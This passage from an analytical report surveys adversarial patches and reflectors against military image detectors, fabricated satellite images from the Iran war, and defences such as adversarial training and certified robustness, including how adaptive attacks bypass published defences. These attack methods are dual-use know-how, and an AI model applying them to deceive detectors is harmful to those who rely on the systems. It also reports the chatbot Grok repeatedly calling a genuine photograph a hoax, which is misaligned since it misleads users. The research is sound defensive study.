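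The best figure, 53.1%, may overstate how well a square would work on later passes. The researchers measured success over the whole sequence, apparently including the views they had used to design the square. For a place with eight views, success on only the four used for the design would give a rate of 50%. The researchers also don't report how often a plain square of the same size would have caused errors. They excluded images with a lot of cloud, a low sun or a steep viewing angle, which made the attack easier.

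The researchers only pasted the squares into satellite images. A physical square would be 50 metres across, and its owner would have to keep it clean and unfaded for months.

Armies have a more obvious use for patches on aircraft, which are too large and move too often to hide under nets. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) tried to make such patches less conspicuous to people. They alternated between raising the detector's loss and bringing the patch's colours closer to those of the aircraft underneath. The patch reduced the detector's average precision from 99.99% to 6.71%, and its colours differed from the aircraft's by about a third less than those of an ordinary adversarial patch.

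The test used five photographs, none taken by a satellite, and a separate patch for each. Plain white and black patches also reduced precision to about 69%, so covering part of the aircraft explains some of the effect. The researchers pasted these patches in digitally too.

### Patches on real cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, were among the first to print patches and photograph them from above. They knew every detail of the detector they attacked, a version of the public model YOLOv3 that they had retrained to find cars in overhead pictures. One patch design was a sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, placed on the ground around the car so that a driver can park between them without altering the car.

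The researchers filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. They measured how much the patch lowered the detector's average score for each car.

| Place | Patch | Fall in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Street, from 40 metres | On the roof | 66% to 80% |
| Street, from 40 metres | Strips on the ground | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, from 60 metres | On the roof | 25%, 49% and 79% |

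A patch that lowers a car's detection score hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. If a car scored 0.9 without a patch, an 80% reduction would lower its score to 0.18, and most detectors would discard the detection. A 25% reduction would leave the score at about 0.68, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the car.

The strips did better than the roof sheet in digital tests of the street scene but worse when printed. Preparing the patterns for simulated rain, snow and fog did not help, even in digital tests with simulated weather. Part of the effect may come simply from covering the car. Random patterns cut the score by 22% to 51% in the digital tests, but the researchers did not print any for comparison.

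Measurements by Du and colleagues suggest that such patches are not a realistic threat to satellite image analysis of cars, although the team concludes that the threat is realistic. In a sharp commercial satellite picture, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. The roof sheet would fill about four pixels by three, which leaves almost no room for a pattern, and the strips would be narrower than a pixel.

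### RAND's test in the desert

Zhang and colleagues tested patches under conditions closer to a military search. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense vegetation, open desert and a few buildings, while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The Jeep carried one or more patches in some runs, and in others the patches lay on the ground along its route.

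The researchers trained three detectors of the same design: one on satellite pictures of many kinds of object, one on overhead pictures of cars and one on drone pictures of a Humvee, a military vehicle. They gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of each detector, printable colours and a patch designed to work at several sizes.

When the researchers digitally added the patches to pictures from the detectors' training collections, detection fell to almost zero. The printed patches were much less effective. They confused the detectors at low heights but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. In the examples the researchers show from around 100 feet, the detectors reported the Jeep as two objects instead of one, so an analyst would still know that something was there.

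None of the three detectors had a label for a Jeep, and two had not been trained on desert pictures. The one trained on satellite pictures often labelled the Jeep a building, even without a patch. But all three put a box around the Jeep in most frames, which is what a hiding attack has to prevent.

A military aircraft may be much further from its target than the drone was. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera about 820,000 feet (250 kilometres) away. With the drone's camera, a pattern one metre wide that worked at 100 feet would have to be 8.2 kilometres wide at that distance. Because military cameras have much more powerful lenses, the researchers estimate that a useful patch could be smaller, but still at least the size of a football field. A patch that size could cover a building or a parked launcher, but would be too large for any vehicle to carry.

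The 100-foot limit applies to this camera, these patches and these detectors. Du and colleagues' patches worked from 40 and 60 metres, or about 130 and 200 feet. The difference probably comes from how many pixels the pattern filled. That number depends on the lens and the sensor as well as the height, so a sharper camera helps the attacker too, unless the defender shrinks the picture before analysing it.

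### A glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also considered a patch far better than their own, one that hides a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames. The detector then sees the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average. At 30 frames a second, the average wait is

100 ÷ 30 = 3.3 seconds

They consider this often enough for well-designed software to track the vehicle. The chance that it stays hidden for ten seconds (300 frames) is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

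This assumes, as a note in their report states, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. But two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a patch that fools the detector in one will very probably fool it in the next. Du and colleagues' results also suggest that errors are correlated, because the patches worked consistently better on some cars than on others.

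Suppose instead that the outcome can change only when the angle or the light does, about every 30 seconds. The patch still hides the vehicle 99% of the time, but it now works or fails for a whole half-minute at a time. The average wait for the first detection rises from 3.3 seconds to about 50 minutes, and the chance of staying hidden for ten minutes is 82%. A real patch would fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how quickly the view changes. A drone circling its target would get new angles sooner than one that hovers.

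A single detection may also be less useful than it seems. If the detector falsely reports a vehicle somewhere in the scene in one frame out of 100, a real vehicle detected just as rarely will not stand out. Long failures are easier to spot, so correlated errors have drawbacks as well as benefits for the attacker.

The calculation does not apply to most satellites, which take single pictures instead of continuous video. With one picture a day and a 1% chance of failure each time, a patch would stay undetected for 100 days on average. However, no physical test has come close to a 99% success rate from such a distance.

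### Radar and bright reflectors

Paint does little against synthetic aperture radar, so Zhang and colleagues considered corner reflectors. Each consists of three metal plates joined at right angles, which send a radar pulse straight back to its source. A reflector only one foot wide can return as strong an echo as a metal ball with a silhouette of 500 square metres. It appears on the radar image as a bright spot that can obscure nearby objects. Reflectors are also cheap and easy to carry.

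The researchers trained a detector to find and identify ten kinds of military vehicle, using public radar pictures of the vehicles that had already been pasted into larger scenes. They then simulated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the pictures, rather than placing real reflectors in a field.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
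| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining with reflectors | 56% |

The third row shows that reflectors on the vehicles substantially reduced the detector's performance, and the last row shows that retraining reversed almost all of that loss. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The researchers also searched for the best positions for three reflectors and found that these were clustered around one vehicle.

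Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide something. A cluster of bright spots usually indicates metal objects, so an analyst who sees one knows where to look or send a camera. Simple software can find such spots without machine learning.

The retraining result is narrower than the table suggests, because it covers only one size of reflector in one position, both of which the defender knew in advance. The researchers expect that larger reflectors, or many together, could hide a scene completely, and retraining could not recover an echo that the radar never separated from the reflectors' stronger signal.

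An enemy can also transmit false radar signals that add objects to the image or hide real ones. The enemy must track the radar accurately to do this, but the false signals deceive people as well as models. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that using models adds little to radar's existing weaknesses.

### What RAND's results leave open

Zhang and colleagues found overall that hiding attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. Their report is the best field evidence available, but it dates from 2022, and all three camera detectors used a design from 2015. Newer models may behave differently. When Mei and colleagues compared many detectors on aerial pictures, which detectors resisted best depended on the attack. The design that best resisted patches on the target was not the one that best resisted patches beside it. A test on a single design is therefore a poor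 guide to how its successors will perform, and the RAND tests did not include vision-language models.

The study also deals only with hiding. The researchers left decoys for later work because of limited time and money and their sponsor's preference. Du and colleagues' patches were also for hiding. Researchers including Fu and colleagues have made models report something false in digital tests, but neither field-test team tried to do this with a printed pattern.

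How long an attack lasts may matter as much as whether it works. Zhang and colleagues compare the contest between attackers and defenders to the radar war of the 1940s, when each side repeatedly found ways to jam the other's equipment and lost the advantage once the enemy adapted. Once analysts find a patch, developers may be able to correct the model within hours, though training staff takes weeks. An attacker using a patch the size of a football field would then have to paint a new one.

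### Decoys and tyres in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have often tried to deceive aerial and satellite surveillance, mostly without patterns computed to fool machine learning models. In August 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks. The Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable tanks and launchers, some of which also imitate the heat and radar echo of the real vehicles. Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. These may pass for real aircraft in a quick look at a single image, but they cast no shadow and return no radar echo.

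Decoys have several advantages over adversarial patches. Their makers do not need to know anything about the enemy's model, or even whether the enemy uses one. A good decoy works from any height at which the real object would be recognisable, and it also deceives the analyst who checks the model's report. But the enemy may eventually inspect it closely enough to notice that it never moves or fires.

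In 2023, satellite pictures of Russia's Engels air base showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of several bombers. Many observers took them for improvised armour against small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, that tyres on the wings make it hard for computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Some missiles compare the view from their camera with a stored picture of the target, and tyres would change the aircraft's outline and surface.

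If Moore is right, putting scrap tyres on bombers is an evasion attack in military use. The tyres would resemble the random patterns in Du and colleagues' digital tests, which weakened the detector without being calculated to do so. But no public measurement shows that the tyres ever caused a missile to miss, and both explanations could be true. The disguise is also easy to study, since anyone with satellite images can collect examples of bombers with tyres and train a model on them.

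In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and struck bombers at several bases. Some of the bombers had tyres on their wings. People steered the drones remotely, with software as a backup, so the raid provides little evidence about whether tyres stop a model from recognising an aircraft.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, combines such detections with satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. The system often made mistakes even when no enemy was trying to fool it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. The system has probably improved since.

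On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, wrote that the strike killed at least 175 people and attributed it to a "targeting error" by the US military. Other counts of the dead are as low as about 150. At least 123 of the dead were children.

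The fullest account of the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation's findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline mentions only AI, although the summary lists it as one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

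The Pentagon had not published its findings by 20 September 2026, the date of Erfan's article. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Without the results, outsiders cannot say how much Maven contributed.

No report alleges that anyone attacked a model. If the images were out of date, the school could have stayed on the target list even with a model that analysed them correctly. But a wrong target passed every check and more than 100 children died, so the case is evidence about the last two steps from a fooled model to harm, which are whether anyone corrects the error and how much damage it does.

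Erfan describes the system as doing work that used to take human analysts hours. That speed makes the targets harder to check. Officers who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, and even if 99% of the targets were correct, ten would be wrong. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who sees the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

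An enemy might be able to exploit this without a mathematical attack on the model. Placing a decoy launcher beside a building could be enough to put the building on the list if nobody has time to look it up.

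## Fabricated satellite images

A fabricated satellite image could pass for a real view from above but shows something that was not there, or leaves out something that was. It can have a similar effect to a decoy launcher, which is a false object in a genuine photograph, but the forger does not need to go near the site. A fabricated image may mislead both people and models, whereas an adversarial example misleads only the model and a person still reads the scene correctly.

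### One building removed

The distinction is harder to apply when most of the picture is real. Suppose a satellite takes a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel picture of a military site at 30 centimetres per pixel. A forger removes a building 12 metres square and fills the gap with gravel like the ground around it. The building covered 40 by 40 pixels, so 99.84% of the picture is still genuine.

| Picture of the site | What a person sees | What the model reports |
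|---|---|---|
| Genuine | A building | A building |
| Adversarial example | A building | No building |
| Building edited out | No building | No building |

The edited picture counts as fabricated even if the forger changed only a few pixels, because anyone who looks at it will believe something false about the site. The model described the picture correctly, so the forger has not, strictly speaking, attacked the model, and training it to resist adversarial examples would not help.

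A forger can also combine fabrication with an adversarial example. After removing the building to deceive people, they could add faint, calculated changes so that fake-detection software accepts the picture.

A genuine satellite image can also mislead when it has a false caption. In late 2025, after Yale researchers found signs of mass killing in satellite images of the Sudanese city of el-Fasher, TikTok users searched Google Maps for more. One video had nearly 10 million views within days, according to EBU's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*, but its imagery dated from March 2024, and the stains it showed were visible in pictures from before the war.

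### How generators make them

Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues gave an early warning about fabricated satellite images in *Deep Fake Geography?* (2021). They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Training improves both, so the generator's pictures become more convincing. Despite the name, the method is unrelated to adversarial examples.

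The generator learned to turn street maps into satellite pictures in the style of a particular city. Another network had to recover the original map from each picture, which kept the pictures consistent with the map's roads and buildings. Given a map of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, near Seattle, the generator could draw the same streets with Seattle's low houses and greenery or with Beijing's taller buildings and dark shadows.

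The researchers also built a detector that measured colours, textures and fine repeating patterns. It distinguished most of the fakes from real pictures, but the researchers had trained and tested it on the output of one generator, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would work on newer generators with different flaws.

Forgers no longer need to train a model, because current image editors can redraw part of a real image from a written request and keep the rest. The roads and coastline they keep are real, so checking them against a map will not expose the fake.

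### Fakes from the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran produced several well-documented cases. The New York Times found more than 110 AI-generated pictures and videos in the first two weeks of the war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. That count covers all kinds of fakes, including many made to look as if they were filmed from the ground.

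In the best-known satellite fake, the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that both showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The first was a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025, and the second was an AI-altered version of the same scene. Iran had struck that base, and genuine satellite pictures show damage there, which may have made the fake more believable.

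The table lists this case and three others. The reach is for a single post.

| What the picture claimed to show | What exposed it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed US radar in Qatar | Vehicles parked exactly as in the older image; buildings that changed shape | Over 950,000 views |
| A jet painted on an Iranian airfield, bombed by mistake | Nonsensical coordinates; an invisible Google watermark | Over 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares |
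| Burning oil fields in Qatar | A visible Gemini watermark; unrealistic smoke | Not reported |
| Explosions at Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery | Nearly identical plumes of smoke added to a real view | Not reported |

The figures for the painted jet come from Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*. The refinery picture came from an account that used the name and stolen logos of MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images and does not post on X.

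One alleged case resembles the missing building. Wolman (2026) writes in *Not Only Missiles and Planes*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, that Iran used AI to erase bomb damage from commercial satellite pictures of its air bases and of oil refineries near Abadan. No other outlet appears to have confirmed this independently, and the article comes from a country at war with Iran.

A great many social media users saw these pictures, but the numbers of views and reactions do not measure how many believed them. No government or armed force is publicly known to have acted on any of them.

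Satellite companies made the fakes harder to check by limiting the real images the public could compare them with. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, lengthened the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. According to DW, such limits are meant to keep people from using the images to choose targets.

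### How well detection works

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how often analysts or software catch fabricated satellite images in circulation. The known cases are mostly ones that somebody caught, so they are no basis for estimating how many fakes went unnoticed. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that probably nobody will notice if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image.

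Some of the clues in the table are flaws that a better generator would avoid. Geometry gives analysts a more lasting test. On flat ground,

shadow length = height ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

When the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre building casts a shadow of about 12 metres and a 20-metre building casts one of about 24 metres. All the shadows in an image should also point the same way. An analyst who knows the height of one real building can work out the sun's angle from its shadow and check whether a suspicious tower's shadow is consistent with that angle. But this test can't detect that a forger has removed a building along with its shadow.

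Another picture of the same place at about the same time is better evidence. Chopra (2026) reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that Vantor used its own satellite pictures to debunk images spreading online that seemed to show the terminal on fire at Niamey airport in Niger.

Software that looks for traces of AI has given mixed results. ImageWhisperer rated the picture of burning oil fields 73% likely to be AI-generated. Another popular detector rated a screen recording of fakes made in Google Earth only 0.8% likely to be AI-generated, according to Tech Brew. A single result from each tool isn't enough to establish its error rate.

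A detector's false alarms matter as much as the fakes it misses. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 satellite images, 40 of them fabricated, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine images. It would flag 36 fakes and 48 genuine images, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong, and an editor who trusted them would discard more genuine images than fabricated ones.

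Watermarks avoid much of this guesswork. Google's image generators add SynthID, a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but Google's software can detect. Fact-checkers found it in the painted jet picture and, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, in the Tehran Times picture, so it can survive at least some sharing on social media. An image without a watermark may still be fake, because a forger can use a generator that doesn't add one.

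An AI watermark does not prove that the event in an image was invented. AFP (2026) found a SynthID watermark in a photograph from Kuwait of a pilot who seemed to have four fingers on each hand. However, a video showed the same scene, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. AFP also found an earlier, blurry version that detection tools classified as real. Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen a genuine photograph.

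### Google Earth's "create image" button

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to the web version of Google Earth. Users chose a place, clicked "create image" and typed what they wanted to see. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) suggested showing pupils how Pompeii looked in AD 78 or showing clients how a shopping district would look on an empty lot in Tokyo.

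The software used the current map view as its starting picture. A generated picture did not replace the map that other people saw. According to Google's instructions for the feature, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, users could refine the result and save it to their own project but not download it directly. Users could still take a screenshot.

Open-source analysts, who investigate events using publicly available information, objected within hours. Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research, asked the tool for images of a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border and a bombed hospital in Gaza. He told NPR that it refused none of his requests (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's journalists made images of a flooded US Capitol and a fire on Kharg Island in Iran. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google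 Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

Google replied that it blocked harmful topics, but the tests contradict this. It also said that anyone unsure about a picture could ask its Gemini app to look for SynthID. Korda objects that few people who see a striking picture will check it, and adds that researchers quickly found the check did not work as promised.

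Reports differ on whether any watermark was visible without software. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, describes only invisible watermarks. Google's instructions also mention a visible one, which Tech Brew confirms but says was easy to crop out. Even a visible label may not help much, since the oil field picture spread with one in the corner. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary warnings often fail to stop people from following harmful advice from AI, though her research concerns text.

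On 31 July, a day after the launch, Google removed the button "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails". It acknowledged that people had shared screenshots that seemed to break its rules, but said that professionals had also found useful applications for it. Google did not immediately answer when Hong asked a week later whether the feature would return, and it does not appear to have announced a return since.

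The tests are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but not that anyone was deceived, since the testers said openly what they had made. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies war footage, did report seeing people use the tool to invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026).

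People could still use AI to alter Google Earth images after the button was removed. The Tehran Times picture had been made that way with Google's AI months before the feature launched. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that the feature only streamlined the process, but he expected the convenience to produce more fakes. A more specific objection was that the feature could weaken trust in Google Earth, which investigators use to check whether other pictures are real.

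### Genuine pictures dismissed as fake

Once people know that such tools exist, anyone can dismiss an inconvenient photograph as AI-generated. Van Ess argues that an official who wants to deny an atrocity does not have to use the tool, but "needs everyone to know the tool exists."

Authentic photographs taken on the ground have already been dismissed as AI-generated. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a picture of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts run by Iranian opposition supporters abroad called it AI-generated, but journalists confirmed that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) points out that the Iranian state has itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication.

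Software can spread the same error. Social media users claimed that a genuine photograph of the bombed school came from a 2021 attack in Kabul, and others asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Grok kept answering for hours that the picture was old, called the news reports a hoax and accepted claims from accounts that offered no evidence.

Tips for spotting fakes can also mislead people. Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, had to defend himself against claims that he was AI-generated. His accusers had noticed garbled English on his blanket. Alimardani and Rigot explain that misspelled decorative English is common on cheap textiles.

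These cases involve ordinary photographs, and denials may not work as well against satellite images. A satellite image can be easier to verify because a second company may have photographed the same place. But most people cannot judge such an image themselves and have to trust whoever explains it.

### States with their own satellites

A government with its own satellites is hard to fool with a picture from social media. It can photograph the site again, use radar if clouds block the view, and compare the result with its own archive. Korda accepts much of this. He thinks fabricated images are unlikely on their own to start wars or influence the choice of targets, and that the greater danger is that they cause panic and sway public opinion.

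The objection is convincing for military decisions that can wait for a second picture. It is weaker when a government has to respond within an hour, or when millions of its citizens have seen a fake and demand action. Secrecy rules can also stop officials from publishing a picture that would disprove the fake.

States that operate satellites can also forge images. A government known to have good satellites is a believable source, and few outsiders can check its claims. Russia published false satellite images after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and Bellingcat exposed them partly by comparing them with Google Earth images.

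### Who is exposed

Smaller states often depend on commercial satellite companies. During the Iran war, a government that relied on publicly available images could have had to wait two weeks for a sharp picture of its own coast. A false report of an attack could have caused harm long before then.

Newsrooms receive pictures through a chain of suppliers, and each may trust the one before it. Der Spiegel removed several pictures of Iran that were very probably AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through a French agency. According to DW, German law generally lets news organisations rely on material from such agencies. These pictures were not satellite images, but a fabricated satellite image could reach newsrooms by the same route.

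Aid agencies use satellite images where fighting or floods keep their staff out, as in Sudan. AFP's journalists used Google's tool to generate fake satellite imagery of floods across Bangladesh. An agency that believed such a picture might send boats and food to the wrong district. No agency is publicly known to have been misled in this way, and the risk is much lower for agencies that get their images directly from a satellite operator.

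A forger who wants to move a market needs people to believe a fake satellite image for only a few minutes. In 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled share prices. That picture was not a satellite image, but a fake satellite image of a burning oil terminal could plausibly unsettle oil prices in the same way. The forger could bet on the price change beforehand and take the profit before anyone published a correction.

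Automated systems that collect public images may have nobody checking for fakes. Suppose a program searches social media for satellite pictures of refineries and raises an alarm after finding five that show a fire. If five accounts post slightly different crops of one fabricated picture, the program may count them as five independent reports, even though its model classifies each one correctly. No public case of this is known in satellite monitoring. Accepting pictures only from satellite operators would prevent most such errors, but the program would have no recent pictures whenever the operators delayed their release.

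## Defences and legal duties

Some defences keep an attack from reaching the model. For example, a program that accepts satellite pictures only from the companies that took them can reject a forgery without any improvement to its model. Other defences catch the model's errors or limit the harm those errors do. Most of the research is on making the model harder to fool.

### Training on attacked pictures

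In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training pictures and teaches the model to label the altered versions correctly. Researchers write this as a min-max problem:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where no value in *δ* is larger than *ε* in either direction

Here *δ* is the list of changes to the pixel values, and E is the average over all training pictures. As before, *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's weights and *L* the loss.

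The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), while the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change (the outer minimum). Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps per picture, which made each training step take about nine times as much computation.

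Their best model leads the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. The attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In April 2026 the model labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. An undefended network on the same list scored 94.78% and 0%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the model as first in June.

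More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the model on 300 million artificial pictures, and they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however large the model and its training set become. Reaching 90% with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. A perfect score on this test may be impossible, because people in a small study also misread about 10% of the attacked pictures. The changes had made a horse, for example, stop looking like a horse.

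### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The leading model on RobustBench's leaderboard seems to give up only about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, but the leaderboard's undefended network is a weak baseline. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with the best undefended models and with undefended networks of exactly the same design.

| Collection | Average accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost, against the best undefended model | Ordinary accuracy lost, against the same design |
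|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The best undefended CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 0.5% of ordinary pictures, compared with 6.3% for the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard. Assuming that every attack fools the undefended model and all errors do equal harm, the RobustBench model would do less harm only if attacks made up more than about 7.3% of the pictures. A road camera will probably never face attacks that often, though one successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

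Adversarial training also works best against the kind of change the developer expected, such as the reflectors in RAND's radar test. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten robust models when attackers could choose among several kinds of change. A model that resists faint changes to every pixel may still misclassify a sign with a sticker on it.

### Certified defences

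A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the model's label for a particular picture. One type of proof limits how fast the output can change. Suppose a model outputs the lead of "stop" over "speed limit", and this lead can never change by more than *K* times the size of the change to the picture. Then

certified radius = lead ÷ *K*

With a lead of 0.5 and a *K* of 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

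The simplest safe value of *K* for a whole network is the product of the values for its layers. If each of ten layers can double a change, *K* is 1,024 and the radius shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.0005. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoided this by building every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change. Its best CIFAR-10 model labelled 92.7% of unaltered pictures correctly and was certifiably correct on 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and on 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a model with two billion weights labelled 57.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and was certifiably correct on 41.2% at a radius of 36/255.

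These radii are small. A change of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by about 0.65 of a step, whereas RobustBench allows 8 steps. A white sticker that covers 10 by 10 black pixels is a change of size √300, or 17.3, which is over 120 times the radius, so the proof does not apply to it.

Another method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any network. The computer adds random noise to many copies of the picture and takes the most common label as the answer. The radius is

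*r* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>1</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>2</sub>))

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares of copies that receive the most common label and the runner-up, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a *σ* of 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. The shares are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and the many runs take time.

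Proofs that a defence works against patches assume a limit on the area of the change instead of its strength. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) labels many copies of a picture, each with a different square covered up. The squares overlap so that at least six of them each completely hide any patch of the expected size. If the copies disagree and one label has exactly six votes, the method chooses that label because it assumes those six copies are the ones with the patch hidden.

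The method certified a correct label for 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against patches covering 2% of the picture. Its accuracy on pictures without patches was 84.5%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. However, by the researchers' formula, the model has to run on 1,176 covered copies of each picture when the patch is 32 pixels wide and the picture is 224 pixels wide. The proof also assumes a single rectangular patch of known size, so it does not cover an attacker who uses two.

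Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may misunderstand what a certificate guarantees. It shows that a small change to the picture would not change the label, not that the label is correct. A model that labelled every picture a stop sign would receive a certificate for every one. If an attacker has already altered a picture enough to change its label, the wrong label can also receive a certificate. The proof usually doesn't cover turning or shifting a picture, because even a small shift changes many pixel values by a lot.

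### Why published defences failed

Most defences have no proof that they work, so researchers judge them by attacking them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed all thirteen defences they examined, which had appeared at leading conferences. Almost all the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

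Defences often fail because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest numbers in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture alter which numbers are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the attacker can no longer use the gradient to work out how to alter the picture. The pictures that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by trial and error. On RobustBench, this defence's accuracy under attack falls from 18.5% to 7.4% when the attacker repeatedly uses a method that needs no gradients.

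Attackers have standard remedies for other obstacles:

- If the defence cleans the picture in a way that blocks the gradient, the attacker runs the cleaning step normally but, when working backwards, treats it as if it had left the picture unchanged. This is usually close enough to the truth.
- If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them.

Under the first remedy, the second-placed model on RobustBench no longer outperforms the network it builds on. The model adds a filtering step to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and its accuracy under the standard attacks was 75.28%. An attack that worked around the filter cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

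Defences can also exploit how a test defines success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes models with extra "dummy" labels that trap attacks. The standard attack pushes a picture towards the easiest wrong label, which is a dummy, and stops there, even though this does not harm the defended system. The test therefore overestimates the model's robustness.

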